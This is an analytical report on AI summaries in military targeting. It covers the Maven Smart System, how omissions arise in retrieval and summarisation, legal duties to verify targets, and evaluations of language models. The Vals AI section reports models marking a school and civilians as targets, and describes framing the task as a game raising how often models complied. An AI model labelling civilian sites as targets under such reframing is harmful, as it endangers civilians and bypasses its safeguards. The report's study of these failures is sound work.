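# Relying on AI summaries in military targeting: omitted information, the duty to verify and responsibility for errors

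## How targets are chosen and where software summarises intelligence

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces decide what to attack and with what means. It relies on intelligence such as satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls, radar tracks and analysts' notes, which may be a day old or ten years old. No commander reads all of this, and staffs have always condensed it. Since 2017 the United States has passed a growing share of that work to software. Some programs detect vehicles and buildings in images, while others combine feeds on one map or rank possible targets. The newest are large language models, which are trained on very large collections of text and generate text themselves. They can answer an analyst's questions about stored reports and summarise them.

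Software of this kind is an AI decision-support system, which collects, filters, ranks or summarises information, or recommends an action, for a human who decides. It gives that person an AI summary, a short account of a larger body of intelligence. The term covers ranked lists and map labels as well as paragraphs, because a map label also summarises images, intercepts and notes (the source reports). An officer who approves an attack from a summary is trusting that it omits nothing important from the source reports. Commanders have a legal duty, set out in a 1977 treaty, to check their targets, and lawyers now have to work out how much of that checking a summary can replace.

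### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human action. A decision-support system only produces information or advice, and a person must act on it before anyone fires. Diplomats at the United Nations have spent years discussing autonomous weapons. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, argue that this focus has overshadowed software that is used earlier in the process and may matter more. They are also wary of the word "support" because it presumes that the software helps. They write that in many instances it appears to diminish the human role instead.

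Armed forces have used simpler decision aids for decades. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such a program always gives the same output for the same input, and an officer can redo the calculation by hand. Systems that learn from data are harder to check, because people often struggle to trace how an input led to an output.

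The Pentagon's public position depends on human involvement in decisions to strike. After a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, Democrats in Congress pressed the department on whether AI had contributed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not specify what levels are appropriate. Even if Hegseth's statement is accurate for every strike in a war, it does not show what the person deciding had on the screen or how long they had to look at it.

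### Four rules of the law of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs attacks whether or not software helps prepare them. Lyngaas reports that it sets no explicit limit on where in the process armed forces may use AI. Four of its rules bear on AI summaries, all of them in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the conduct of attacks. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at military objectives, combatants, and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected, and to take feasible steps to limit harm to civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. In case of doubt,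 an attacker must treat a person as a civilian and must presume that an object normally in civilian use, such as a house or a school, is not serving the enemy's military action.

Treaties bind only the states that join them. The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. Customary law still binds both. It comes from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and it includes distinction, proportionality and the duty to take feasible precautions. Governments have disputed how far the rule in case of doubt is customary, and that dispute matters most when the information about a target is incomplete.

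### From first image to damage assessment

Suppose analysts suspect that a warehouse at the edge of a town holds rockets, and a clinic stands across the road. In American practice, the warehouse can become a target in two ways. Deliberate targeting applies when the staff has time to put it in a plan, and dynamic targeting applies when someone identifies it too late for that. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, warns against equating deliberate targets with fixed ones, because planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets. A building that nobody had noticed until the middle of a battle is a dynamic target, although it doesn't move.

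The deliberate route begins with collecting intelligence. Drones and satellites photograph the area while other sensors pick up radar returns and communications. This can produce more material than analysts are able to review. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that some drone footage went unwatched during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Computer-vision models now make the first pass, finding possible targets in live video. The screen shows each one in a yellow box, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. At the warehouse, that analyst might see a box around a lorry by the loading door.

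The warehouse then needs an entry in a target database, and every later step starts from this entry, however old it is. In an American air operations centre, one team keeps the records of enemy forces up to date so that targeting staff can pull the most current version. Staff describe a target by its physical features, function, surroundings and the times at which it is open to attack, among other things. The U.S. Air Force concedes that staff usually cannot observe a target's function directly, and that reaching a plausible conclusion about it can take speculation as well as deduction. A camera can record the warehouse's roof and loading door, but not the fact that the rockets left in March.

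Development is the analytical stage, in which staff work out how the warehouse fits into a larger system (here, the enemy's supply of rockets) and what attacking it would achieve. Staff have a lot to read, so language models have an obvious use. Palantir, which builds the main American platform, describes one tool for analysing documents that users upload and another that supplies assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information. An analyst could ask such a tool for everything on file about the warehouse and get back one page instead of two hundred reports. These descriptions come from unpublished company documents that CSIS reviewed. They are good evidence that the functions exist, but not of how well they work or how often targeting staffs use them.

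Intelligence staff then vet the proposed target by checking the accuracy of the information and analysis behind it, with help from the national intelligence agencies. After vetting comes validation, in which staff check whether the warehouse still plays a part in the enemy's system and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war. The U.S. Air Force treats validation as continuous until forces attack the target or staff drop it. Candidates then go on a list. The joint target list holds targets open to attack, the restricted target list holds those that forces may attack only under set conditions, and the no-strike list, where the clinic belongs, holds those they must not attack.

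That list reflects both law and policy. In a reservation to *AJP-3.9* (2016), NATO's targeting doctrine until 2021, Germany insisted that an entity may be listed for policy reasons alone, so attacking a listed entity does not always violate the law. On the American platform's map, blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. The operator therefore sees the clinic's protection as one more label, which appears only if somebody has recorded the clinic.

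As targets are chosen, judge advocates, the military lawyers who serve with commands, advise on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, a force's own orders about when it may fire. Software has a smaller documented role in this legal review. Lyngaas describes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrating how potential targets move into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. A lawyer who works solely inside that workflow sees only what it displays. Palantir's documents also mention a policy library that runs on a language model, but it supports decisions about sharing intelligence with allies, not about the lawfulness of strikes.

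Planners must also estimate the harm to civilians. Broadly, they choose a weapon, work out how far its blast and fragments would reach, and count the buildings within that distance and the people likely to be inside them at the planned hour. For the warehouse, the estimate depends largely on the clinic, where a smaller bomb or a different hour might prevent harm. Nadibaidze and colleagues list calculating weapon effects among the tasks that decision-support systems can perform. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the record of who uses the neighbouring buildings.

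The staff ranks its targets by priority in a single list and submits it to the joint force commander, who approves all or part of it. If the likely effects on civilians exceed a national threshold, the target counts as sensitive and the commander must notify higher authority. Software also proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the target. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the strike from the same interface.

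When the order reaches a unit, its planners and intelligence specialists should make sure that the information is valid. The doctrine lists details for them to check, including the coordinates of the aim point, the fuse settings and the collateral damage considerations, but it ties this check to cases in which electronic transfer of the data fails or is unavailable. This is a sensible guard against copying errors, but it does not address entries that were wrong before they were sent.

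After the strike, staff use drones and satellites to observe the target again and assess whether the strike had the effect the commander wanted. On the American platform, a user can follow the result on the same screen that was used to send the order.

The dynamic route leaves less time for all this. If a drone crew saw men carrying rockets into the warehouse at noon, and a launch looked likely by one o'clock, the staff would work through a sequence that American officers call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In a reservation to NATO's doctrine, Italy placed the positive identification of a dynamic target in the "fix" step, while the mission is under way. An hour leaves little time for distant agencies to vet the intelligence or for anyone to open old source reports, so the person who decides relies more on what is already on the screen. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who led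 US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, told an audience at Vanderbilt University in 2026 that his command had built a system that could attack more than a thousand targets dynamically in 24 hours, as Lyngaas reports.

### The Maven Smart System

The platform in these examples is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, beginning with software that searched drone imagery. Google, an early partner, pulled out after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest, and Palantir took over the work. The name "Maven" still covers a wider programme that includes the computer-vision models, and users see the output of those models, along with much else, on the Maven Smart System. Other armed forces have comparable tools, and Nadibaidze and colleagues review those reported in Ukraine and Israel.

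In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a book on the project, described the display as "Google Earth for war", a map with white dots, each labelled with its elevation, its coordinates, what is there and whether it is friend or foe. The inputs include satellites, radars, drones and intelligence reports, according to a Reuters account that GovCon Wire relays. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, by Manson's count, and industry sources have told CSIS that the figure has since risen significantly. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the project, recalled that his people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it.

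A dot or a box is already a summary, and an early episode in Manson's account shows that it can leave out a lot. The project had hoped to tell men, women and children apart, but Microsoft, which supplied some of the first algorithms, found subclasses of objects too hard to recognise and settled for two labels, "people" and "vehicles". Experienced human screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, sometimes from a few pixels, but the algorithms could not. Manson stresses that the case is old and that the algorithms have improved, notably while the United States was helping Ukraine to find Russian launchers.

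By March 2026 every American combatant command used the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a programme of record, which brings a regular line in the defence budget. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and at more than 100,000 in September, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Manson counted just over 25,000 accounts at the end of March, so Mazol and Manson were probably counting different things.

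Officials measure the gain in speed and volume. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At the conference Harper covered, Stanley said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, or about 340 a day. None of these figures measures how many targets were correctly identified. CSIS writes that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it infers this from users' ability to validate the machine's labels and gives no measurement of accuracy.

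Language models came after the image software and reach the platform through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects a chosen model to the data. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that the models can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. An unnamed official at the same agency credited the models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. A 2023 Palantir demonstration, which illustrated plans rather than a working command post, showed an analyst typing questions about the battlefield and receiving information and proposed courses of action.

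It is less certain which models have done this work in war. Palantir and the AI company Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had used Claude with Maven in planning attacks on Iran. Several unnamed people familiar with US operations told Lyngaas that AI tools like Claude had sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. But *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) reports that in June Stanley credited Grok Gov, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with greatly increasing efficiency when US forces struck 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Stanley made that statement under oath in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre. He had a reason to stress Grok's value, because the Pentagon was arguing in the case that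 a shutdown would harm national security. Before his declaration, CSIS had named Anthropic as the company behind Maven's language-model functions up to then.

Both models may have been in use, or one may have replaced the other during the campaign. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that by September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. The model that writes a platform's summaries can therefore change while the platform's name and interface stay the same, and a commander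 who had learned where one model tended to fail would have to learn this again for the next.

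## What a summary can leave out

Software that condenses two hundred reports on the warehouse to one page has to leave out nearly everything in them, and most of that loss does no harm. Here, "omission" means decision-relevant information that is missing from what the decision-maker sees. Information is decision-relevant if it could change whether the target counts as a military objective, how much civilian harm to expect, or how and when to attack. A queue of families at the warehouse door meets that test, while the colour of the roof rarely does. Lawyers also use "omission" to mean a person's failure to act, which is a separate matter because a summary can lack a crucial fact whether or not the officer reading it has behaved properly.

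### Omissions and other errors

Suppose that in April, after the rockets had left the warehouse, a charity began handing out flour there. On 12 April, a drone crew reported families queueing at the loading door, and no other report mentions them. A summary written in May could go wrong in several ways.

| Error | The summary contains | The source reports contain |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "Guards at the loading door on 12 April" | Families at the loading door on 12 April |
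| Fabrication | "Rockets visible on 3 May" | Nothing from 3 May |
| Stale statement | "The warehouse holds rockets" | Rockets in January, no later sighting |
| Misleading framing | "No reports of civilians inside" | No sign that anyone has looked inside since January |
| Omission | Rockets in January, lorries in February | The same, and the queue on 12 April |

Engineers call a fabrication a hallucination. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, Viveros Álvarez (2024) says a system hallucinates when it perceives patterns or objects that do not exist, and warns that this could lead to attacks on innocent civilians. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) distinguishes fabrications from distortions of source material. In its tests on book-length texts, fabrications made up 95 per cent of the unfaithful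 statements. It scores the retention of key facts separately, because a summary with neither fault can still omit a key fact.

The categories overlap. "The warehouse holds rockets" is a stale statement, but it misleads because it omits the date. Experts who judged AI answers to questions about research papers met the same problem in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026). They applied two codes when an answer was both incomplete and incorrect, and they treated a timeline without a required event as incomplete.

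Omissions also require a different check from fabrications. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) defines hallucinated items as those that appear in the generated summary but in neither the source nor a reference summary, which serves as the model answer. It defines omitted items as those that appear in the reference summary but not in the generated one. A reader can therefore find a fabrication by checking the summary against the source reports, but needs some idea of what the summary should have contained to find an omission.

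Medical researchers have tried to supply that view, because hospitals already use language models to write up patients' records. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognise important facts, using summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. This assumes that the clinicians included the right facts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of their two collections, 56 per cent of the discrepancies were missing facts. The standard was strict, since a good short note may leave some things out, but the notes were plainly not a complete guide to what a summary should include.

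Judging which details matter is also difficult. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of each detail, the grades matched barely more often than chance would predict. Grades from another pair of models, which used a written rubric, matched much more closely. A targeting staff has an advantage because the law already specifies some of the facts that matter, such as civilian use, but someone still has to decide whether a detail like a queue at a door is a sign of civilian use.

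### Why omissions are hard to notice

A false statement in a summary can conflict with something the reader already knows. For example, an officer who reads "guards at the loading door" may have watched the drone video and object. If the summary instead omits the line about the queue, nothing on the screen contradicts the remaining lines, and each of them passes a check against its source report. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, write that automatic checks have the same problem because an omitted fact "leaves no output span to verify".

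Karkehabadi and colleagues built a test from 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair covered a chosen fact and the other lacked it. The best of the ordinary checkers they tried ranked the defective summary as more suspect about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Their own method replaces the fact in the source, but not in the summary, with a plausible alternative, for example "three quarters" with "two thirds". A language model then calculates how probable the summary's wording is given each version of the source. The probability should fall when the source changes if the summary contains the fact, and should barely change if it doesn't. This method raised the figure to between 76 and 83 per cent, depending on the model. But harmless rewording of the source also changed the probabilities, and when the researchers corrected a simpler version of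 the method for that, it scored only about 60 per cent. The method also needs someone to name the fact in advance, and staff who already knew to look for the flour queue would not need the test.

Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in the checkers companies use, in which a second language model compares a note with its source. They tested eight checker designs on pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one planted error. When the error was added or altered content, the checkers scored the flawed note below the sound one in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs. When it was an omission, they did so in 50 to 63 per cent, where chance would give 50. Asking explicitly whether anything important was missing did not help much. Checkers that answered that question yes or no flagged about 40 per cent of the notes with omissions, but also 32 per cent of the perfect ones. The checker that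 worked best listed the facts in the transcript and looked for each in turn, but it still found only 37 per cent of the notes with omissions.

People may not share this weakness in spotting omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But they caught only a quarter to a third of either, and the task was different, so the study offers little reassurance to an officer reading a target summary.

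An older experiment, described in Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999, chapter *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*), tested whether experts adjust for what they have not been shown. Experienced mechanics saw a diagram with seven branches of reasons why a car might not start, including "all other problems", and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each. A second group of mechanics saw the diagram without three of its branches. They should have moved all the missing cases into "all other problems", but they raised that category by only half as much as needed. People who were not mechanics did worse. Heuer expected gaps to be harder to recognise in intelligence work, where nobody has a standard list of parts.

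He also observed that people place more confidence in evidence that is consistent. This makes an omission worse than a loss of information. The April report is the only item in the file that does not fit with a rocket store. Without it, the other reports agree, and the officer has reason to be more confident in a wrong conclusion.

### From the field to the screen

The fact that families now use the warehouse can be lost at six points before it reaches the commander. It may go uncollected, or sit in a system that isn't connected to the one in use. The search may miss it or rank it below the cut-off. The model may drop it while condensing the text, or keep it but leave out its date, the doubt attached to it or another analyst's dissent. Small losses add up. If each of the six steps kept 98 out of every 100 facts, about 89 would reach the commander.

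A summary cannot include facts that nobody recorded. A drone that watches a road for launchers does not record who visits a warehouse two streets away. Commanders set priorities for collection, and these mostly concern the enemy, so the file on a neighbourhood's civilian life tends to contain little. A summary can still show the gap with a line such as "no images since January", which is itself relevant to the targeting decision.

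**Connection.** Someone may record a fact where the targeting software cannot reach it. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) cites unnamed people as saying that, in the Minab case, an analyst's remark sat in a tool with no link to the target database. If so, even a summary of every report in that database would have lacked the remark.

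A language model's summary differs from an ordinary digest because retrieval software first selects what the model will read. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a military product that combines search and summary. The company Primer markets software that picks Russian speech out of intercepted audio, translates it and condenses it to bullet points. The company also claims that the software filters out music and speech in other languages. If the filter works as advertised, it would also remove anything a civilian said in Ukrainian on the same channel.

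Much about the design of military systems is secret, but commercial systems commonly split documents into passages and convert each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts the user's question in the same way and measures how close each passage is to it. Many systems also look for matching words. If the drone crew gave only a grid reference and the analyst searches for the warehouse by name, the April report may not come up.

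The software ranks the passages it has found and sends only the top of the list, say the first 20, to the language model with the question. If 22 reports about lorries and rockets rank above the report of the flour queue, that report is 23rd and the model never receives it. Telling the model to be thorough makes no difference, because it can only use the 20 passages it received. The same omission occurs without a language model whenever a screen shows only the top ten items of a longer list.

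A model can omit facts when it compresses many passages into a summary. It generates the summary one word or part of a word at a time, calculating at each step which continuations are probable given the passages, the question and the text so far. Unless the developers add a separate step, it never lists the facts in the passages and checks that the summary includes them. If 19 passages concern lorries and one concerns flour, the likely result is a fluent paragraph about lorries that can omit the flour even though every sentence is accurate.

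A summary can also keep a fact but change its meaning by dropping its date, the doubt about it or an analyst's disagreement. For example, it might shorten "Possible rocket store, one source, January" to "rocket store" and omit a second analyst's view that the crates held pipes. Human writers do this too. In one of the consultations that Fox and colleagues examined, the clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion" but recorded a definite diagnosis in the note.

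Heuer gives an arithmetical reason for a summary to keep a report's stated uncertainty. If a report is 75 per cent likely to be true, and a true report would make some further event 75 per cent likely, the chance that the report is true and the event happens is only about 56 per cent (0.75 × 0.75). An officer who sees neither figure will probably treat both the report and the event as certain. Stating the uncertainty may not be enough, however, because Heuer thought a plausible report probably affects an analyst's thinking just as much when it carries a warning about its source.

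### How the question steers the summary

The wording of a question affects both the search and the writing. Take an invented file with 40 passages about the warehouse, one of which describes the flour queue. An analyst types "Is this a military site?" Passages about rockets, guards and military lorries lie close to that question, so they fill the top places, and the model writes a paragraph from them:

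> Analysts recorded rockets in the building in January. Covered lorries called at night in February. A fence surrounds the site.

Another analyst types "Is there any sign of civilian use?" The queue now ranks near the top, and the model has a reason to mention it:

> On 12 April a drone crew saw families queueing at the loading door. The purpose of the queue is unclear.

Both paragraphs are accurate and answer their questions fairly, but neither gives an officer enough information to decide whether to attack. The officer would need to know about both the families, which the first paragraph omits, and the rockets, which the second omits. A better search might have found the queue in response to the first question, since civilian use bears on whether a site is military. But the drone crew's sentence contains no military words, so the software would have to recognize that a queue for flour is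 relevant to the building's status.

Completeness, the share of decision-relevant information that reaches the summary, depends on what it is measured against. Karkehabadi and colleagues took their test material from a collection in which each meeting summary answers a particular query. Such a summary can answer its query completely and still omit other things said at the meeting. In targeting, completeness has to be measured against the decision to attack. An analyst's question is usually narrower than that decision, and it often contains the answer the analyst expects.

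*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* records cases in which a model answered a related question instead of the one experts had asked. An analyst who asks what the warehouse is used for today might get an accurate account of what it was built for.

Standing alerts have the same weakness, even though they go off without anyone typing a question. Wood and colleagues report Palantir's claim that its MetaConstellation platform, which combines data from many sensors, can notify users when the data satisfy rules they have set. A staff that writes a rule for launchers but none for new civilian activity will get no alert about the flour.

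### An invented example with 1,000 targets

The following numbers are invented, and the 90 per cent in particular is a convenient figure, not a measurement. A list holds 1,000 targets. Since the staff compiled it, 2 per cent of the sites have changed to civilian use, which makes 20. One source report records each change, and the system surfaces such a report 90 per cent of the time. The expected number of changed sites that reach the commander unmarked is:

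1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2

The system misses two changes on average, but it might miss none. If the misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 20 changes is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. In roughly seven cases out of eight, the list will contain at least one civilian site that the system has not flagged.

The system is still useful. Before it ran, 1 target in 50 was wrong. If it raises no false alarms, it marks 18 targets on average and leaves 982 unmarked, of which about 1 in 490 is wrong. But the two wrong targets it misses look exactly like the other 980. If the staff picked 50 unmarked targets at random and read every source report on them, they would have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two.

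More reports per site would help, provided the system's misses are independent of one another. If three reports record each change and the system misses each report 10 per cent of the time, the chance that it misses all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. The expected number of unmarked sites then falls from 2 to 0.02, or one site in every fifty lists of this length.

Reports are independent if losing one makes it no more likely that the others are lost. Reports about the same building often aren't independent. All three might use the building's new name while the analyst searches for the old one, or all three might be stored in the same unconnected system. They are then missed together, and the chance of missing all three stays at 10 per cent. Even a partly shared fault removes most of the benefit of having three reports. If a common fault hides all three reports at 5 per cent of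 the changed sites, and separate faults bring each report's own miss rate up to 10 per cent, the system misses all three at about 5 per cent of the sites. That is fifty times the figure for independent reports, and it leaves one unmarked civilian site on the list.

Several reports can also repeat the same information. Heuer warned that many related reports may be no more informative than a single one. If three reports repeat one drone crew's observation, they also repeat any mistake the crew made. A count such as "three sources" at the foot of a summary can therefore mean very little unless the summary also shows where each statement came from, when it was collected and how it was altered (its provenance).

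### Hard cases

Suppose the April report is one click away, behind a link labelled "Sources (214)". Under a strict definition, the report is omitted because the commander does not see it. That seems harsh, since a summary is meant to let people look up the detail when they need it. But if everything one click away counted as present, every summary would include the whole database and nothing could be omitted.

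A more useful test is whether the screen gives the reader a reason to click. A line like "one report conflicts with this assessment" does, even if it does not describe the families, because the commander most needs to know that a conflict exists. If the screen shows only a count of 214 sources, the reader has no such reason, so the fact behind the link counts as omitted. Whether the commander should have opened the link anyway is a separate question about the commander's conduct.

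A summary may also omit a fact from one part but include it in another. Fox and colleagues found that about half of the most serious facts in their medical notes appeared more than once, so they also tested notes with only one of the mentions removed. The best of their eight checkers did no better than chance on notes where the fact was still fully stated elsewhere. In targeting, the location of the remaining mention matters. An officer who works from a map labelled "rocket store" will not see the flour queue if it is mentioned only in the fourth paragraph of an attached note.

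A summary can be incomplete even if a human assistant would have left out the same fact, because the definition concerns the commander's decision, and the commander is equally uninformed whether software or a person wrote the summary. If staff habits set the standard, a summary written by software would count as complete whenever a careless staff would have left out the same facts. How well people perform is relevant to a separate question, which is whether an armed force should use software or staff for the task.

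A better version of this objection is that if any competent assistant would have passed over a report, it may not have looked important at the time. Earlier hints seem obvious after a strike on a civilian building. To guard against this, one can ask whether a careful reader on the day, knowing what the staff then knew, would have changed the decision or asked for another look. A report of families queuing at a supposed rocket store would easily meet this test, but a note that someone had painted the outside wall probably would not.

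Two details that are weak hints on their own can matter together. One report might mention fresh paint on a building, and another a bus that stops outside it at eight each morning. An AI assistant could reasonably leave out either detail, but an analyst who read both might suspect the building is a school and send a drone to check. If the software evaluates each passage separately, it can drop both, and the summary then also omits the connection between them, which no single report contains.

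## How complete and accurate the outputs are

A tester can score an AI summary for truth (whether each statement matches the source reports), for completeness (whether it includes the decision-relevant facts), or for the final judgement drawn from it (whether the site really was a military objective). These scores can differ, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which one it reports. A summary of the warehouse file that included the rockets and the lorries but left out the people queuing for flour would earn full marks for truth. If bad weather then stopped the attack, the outcome would also be right, and nobody would notice the omission.

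Armed forces publish few figures, so most of the evidence on omissions comes from medicine, where a clinician can compare a note with the transcript of the consultation.

### Medical notes and research papers

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted fabrications and omissions separately. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from consultation transcripts under 18 set-ups, and clinicians checked them sentence by sentence. They found fabricated material in 191 of the 12,999 note sentences (1.47 per cent). They also judged that the notes had wrongly left out the content of 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45 per cent). Of these errors, 84 fabrications and 286 omissions were major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

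There were more than three major omissions for every major fabrication. These counts are a better comparison than the two percentages, which have different denominators. The omission rate also looks lower than it should because its denominator includes greetings, repetitions and small talk, which a good note leaves out. If only a quarter of the transcript sentences had contained anything worth recording, the notes would have omitted about 14 per cent of those.

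However, the totals combine results from good and bad set-ups, and the researchers brought major errors below the rates reported for human note-takers by changing the prompts and the workflow. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, a company that sells this kind of software. The task was also easier than an analyst's, because the model received one short conversation in full and there was no search that could miss information. The book-length texts in the tests described earlier are closer in length to an intelligence file, but they are connected texts, whereas an intelligence file contains fragments from different sensors and years.

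Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts to look for conclusions broader than the originals. Omitting the limits of a finding can make a summary false. For example, "the treatment worked in this group of patients" may become "the treatment works". DeepSeek, GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison with summaries by people, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models.

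That test measured only one aspect of accuracy. The models it tested are also out of date, but the newer ones tended to do worse than the older ones, so later releases may still have the fault. In a target file, the same change of tense would produce an outdated statement such as "the warehouse holds rockets".

### Satellite images of the school in Minab

The most discussed military test of 2026 used images instead of reports. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes how the company, an independent evaluator in San Francisco, showed commercial models real satellite images of a school in Minab and had them mark and prioritise targets. The school stands beside a military complex, and a US strike had hit it in February. The images dated from 2024 and 2025, according to an Albanian news report, *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin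 shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, and one showed a playground with children. A wall had separated the school from the complex for years. The images therefore contained some evidence of civilian use.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69 per cent of ordinary trials and in 72 per cent when the researchers presented the task as a video game. The 69 per cent figure is in the headline of IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare* gives the counts as 22 of 32 and 23 of 32, a difference of one response. Ordinary sampling error on 22 out of 32 gives a range of roughly 51 to 82 per cent, which applies only to repeated runs on these images. Because the trials covered one school, they are very weak evidence of how often the model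 would mark a different one.

Comparisons between companies also need care, because a model that leaves the school unmarked may not have recognised it. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Opus 5.5 marked the school at double the rate of any model from another company, and that OpenAI's three models never marked it when asked plainly. Știrile ProTV reports that the same three models marked it in 28, 41 and 34 per cent of responses when the researchers called the task a game. The images showed a school in both cases, so at least part of the original zero probably came from reluctance to mark anything. The Albanian report's figures for the drone images fit this explanation, with GPT-6 Astra marking at least one target in 6 per cent of responses to plain requests and in 92 per cent when told it was playing a game.

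The same confusion affects comparisons over time. According to NDTV, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, marked targets in only 6 per cent of its answers on the satellite images, against 92 per cent for Opus 5.5. The older model's record shows little about how well it can interpret the images, because it could not mark the school in answers where it marked nothing. If the 92 per cent and the 69 per cent describe the same trials, Opus 5.5 included the school in about three-quarters of the answers in which it marked anything. That figure is closer to what a targeting staff would want to know, because a staff that has installed a tool for marking targets will have made sure that it marks them.

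The satellite test scored a final judgement about a building, made from pictures alone. There was no file of reports to condense, so the test does not measure completeness in the usual way, but it shows how a label can lose evidence. The playground was in one of the images, and the label "military target" does not mention it.

Vals AI set out to learn whether models would refuse such work. It says it did not test how accurately they pick targets, whether their choices comply with the law of war, or how they would perform within the American military's own procedures. The models were commercial versions, and companies may supply armed forces with different ones, according to UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting. In NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, an Anthropic spokesperson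 said that the evaluation assesses image recognition, not competence in any real operation. This is a fair limit on the result, though image recognition is part of what targeting platforms do. The test also gives no evidence that software selected the school for the actual attack.

### People seen from drones

Vals AI also built a 3D computer scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, soldiers, civilians, journalists and medics. It saved frames from almost 200 camera positions, imitating attack, bomber and observer drones, and asked models to draw boxes around military targets. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 73 per cent of responses to plain requests and Opus 5.5 in 71 per cent. These figures measure how often the models complied, not how often they made errors, because a box counts whether it is around an armoured vehicle or an ambulance.

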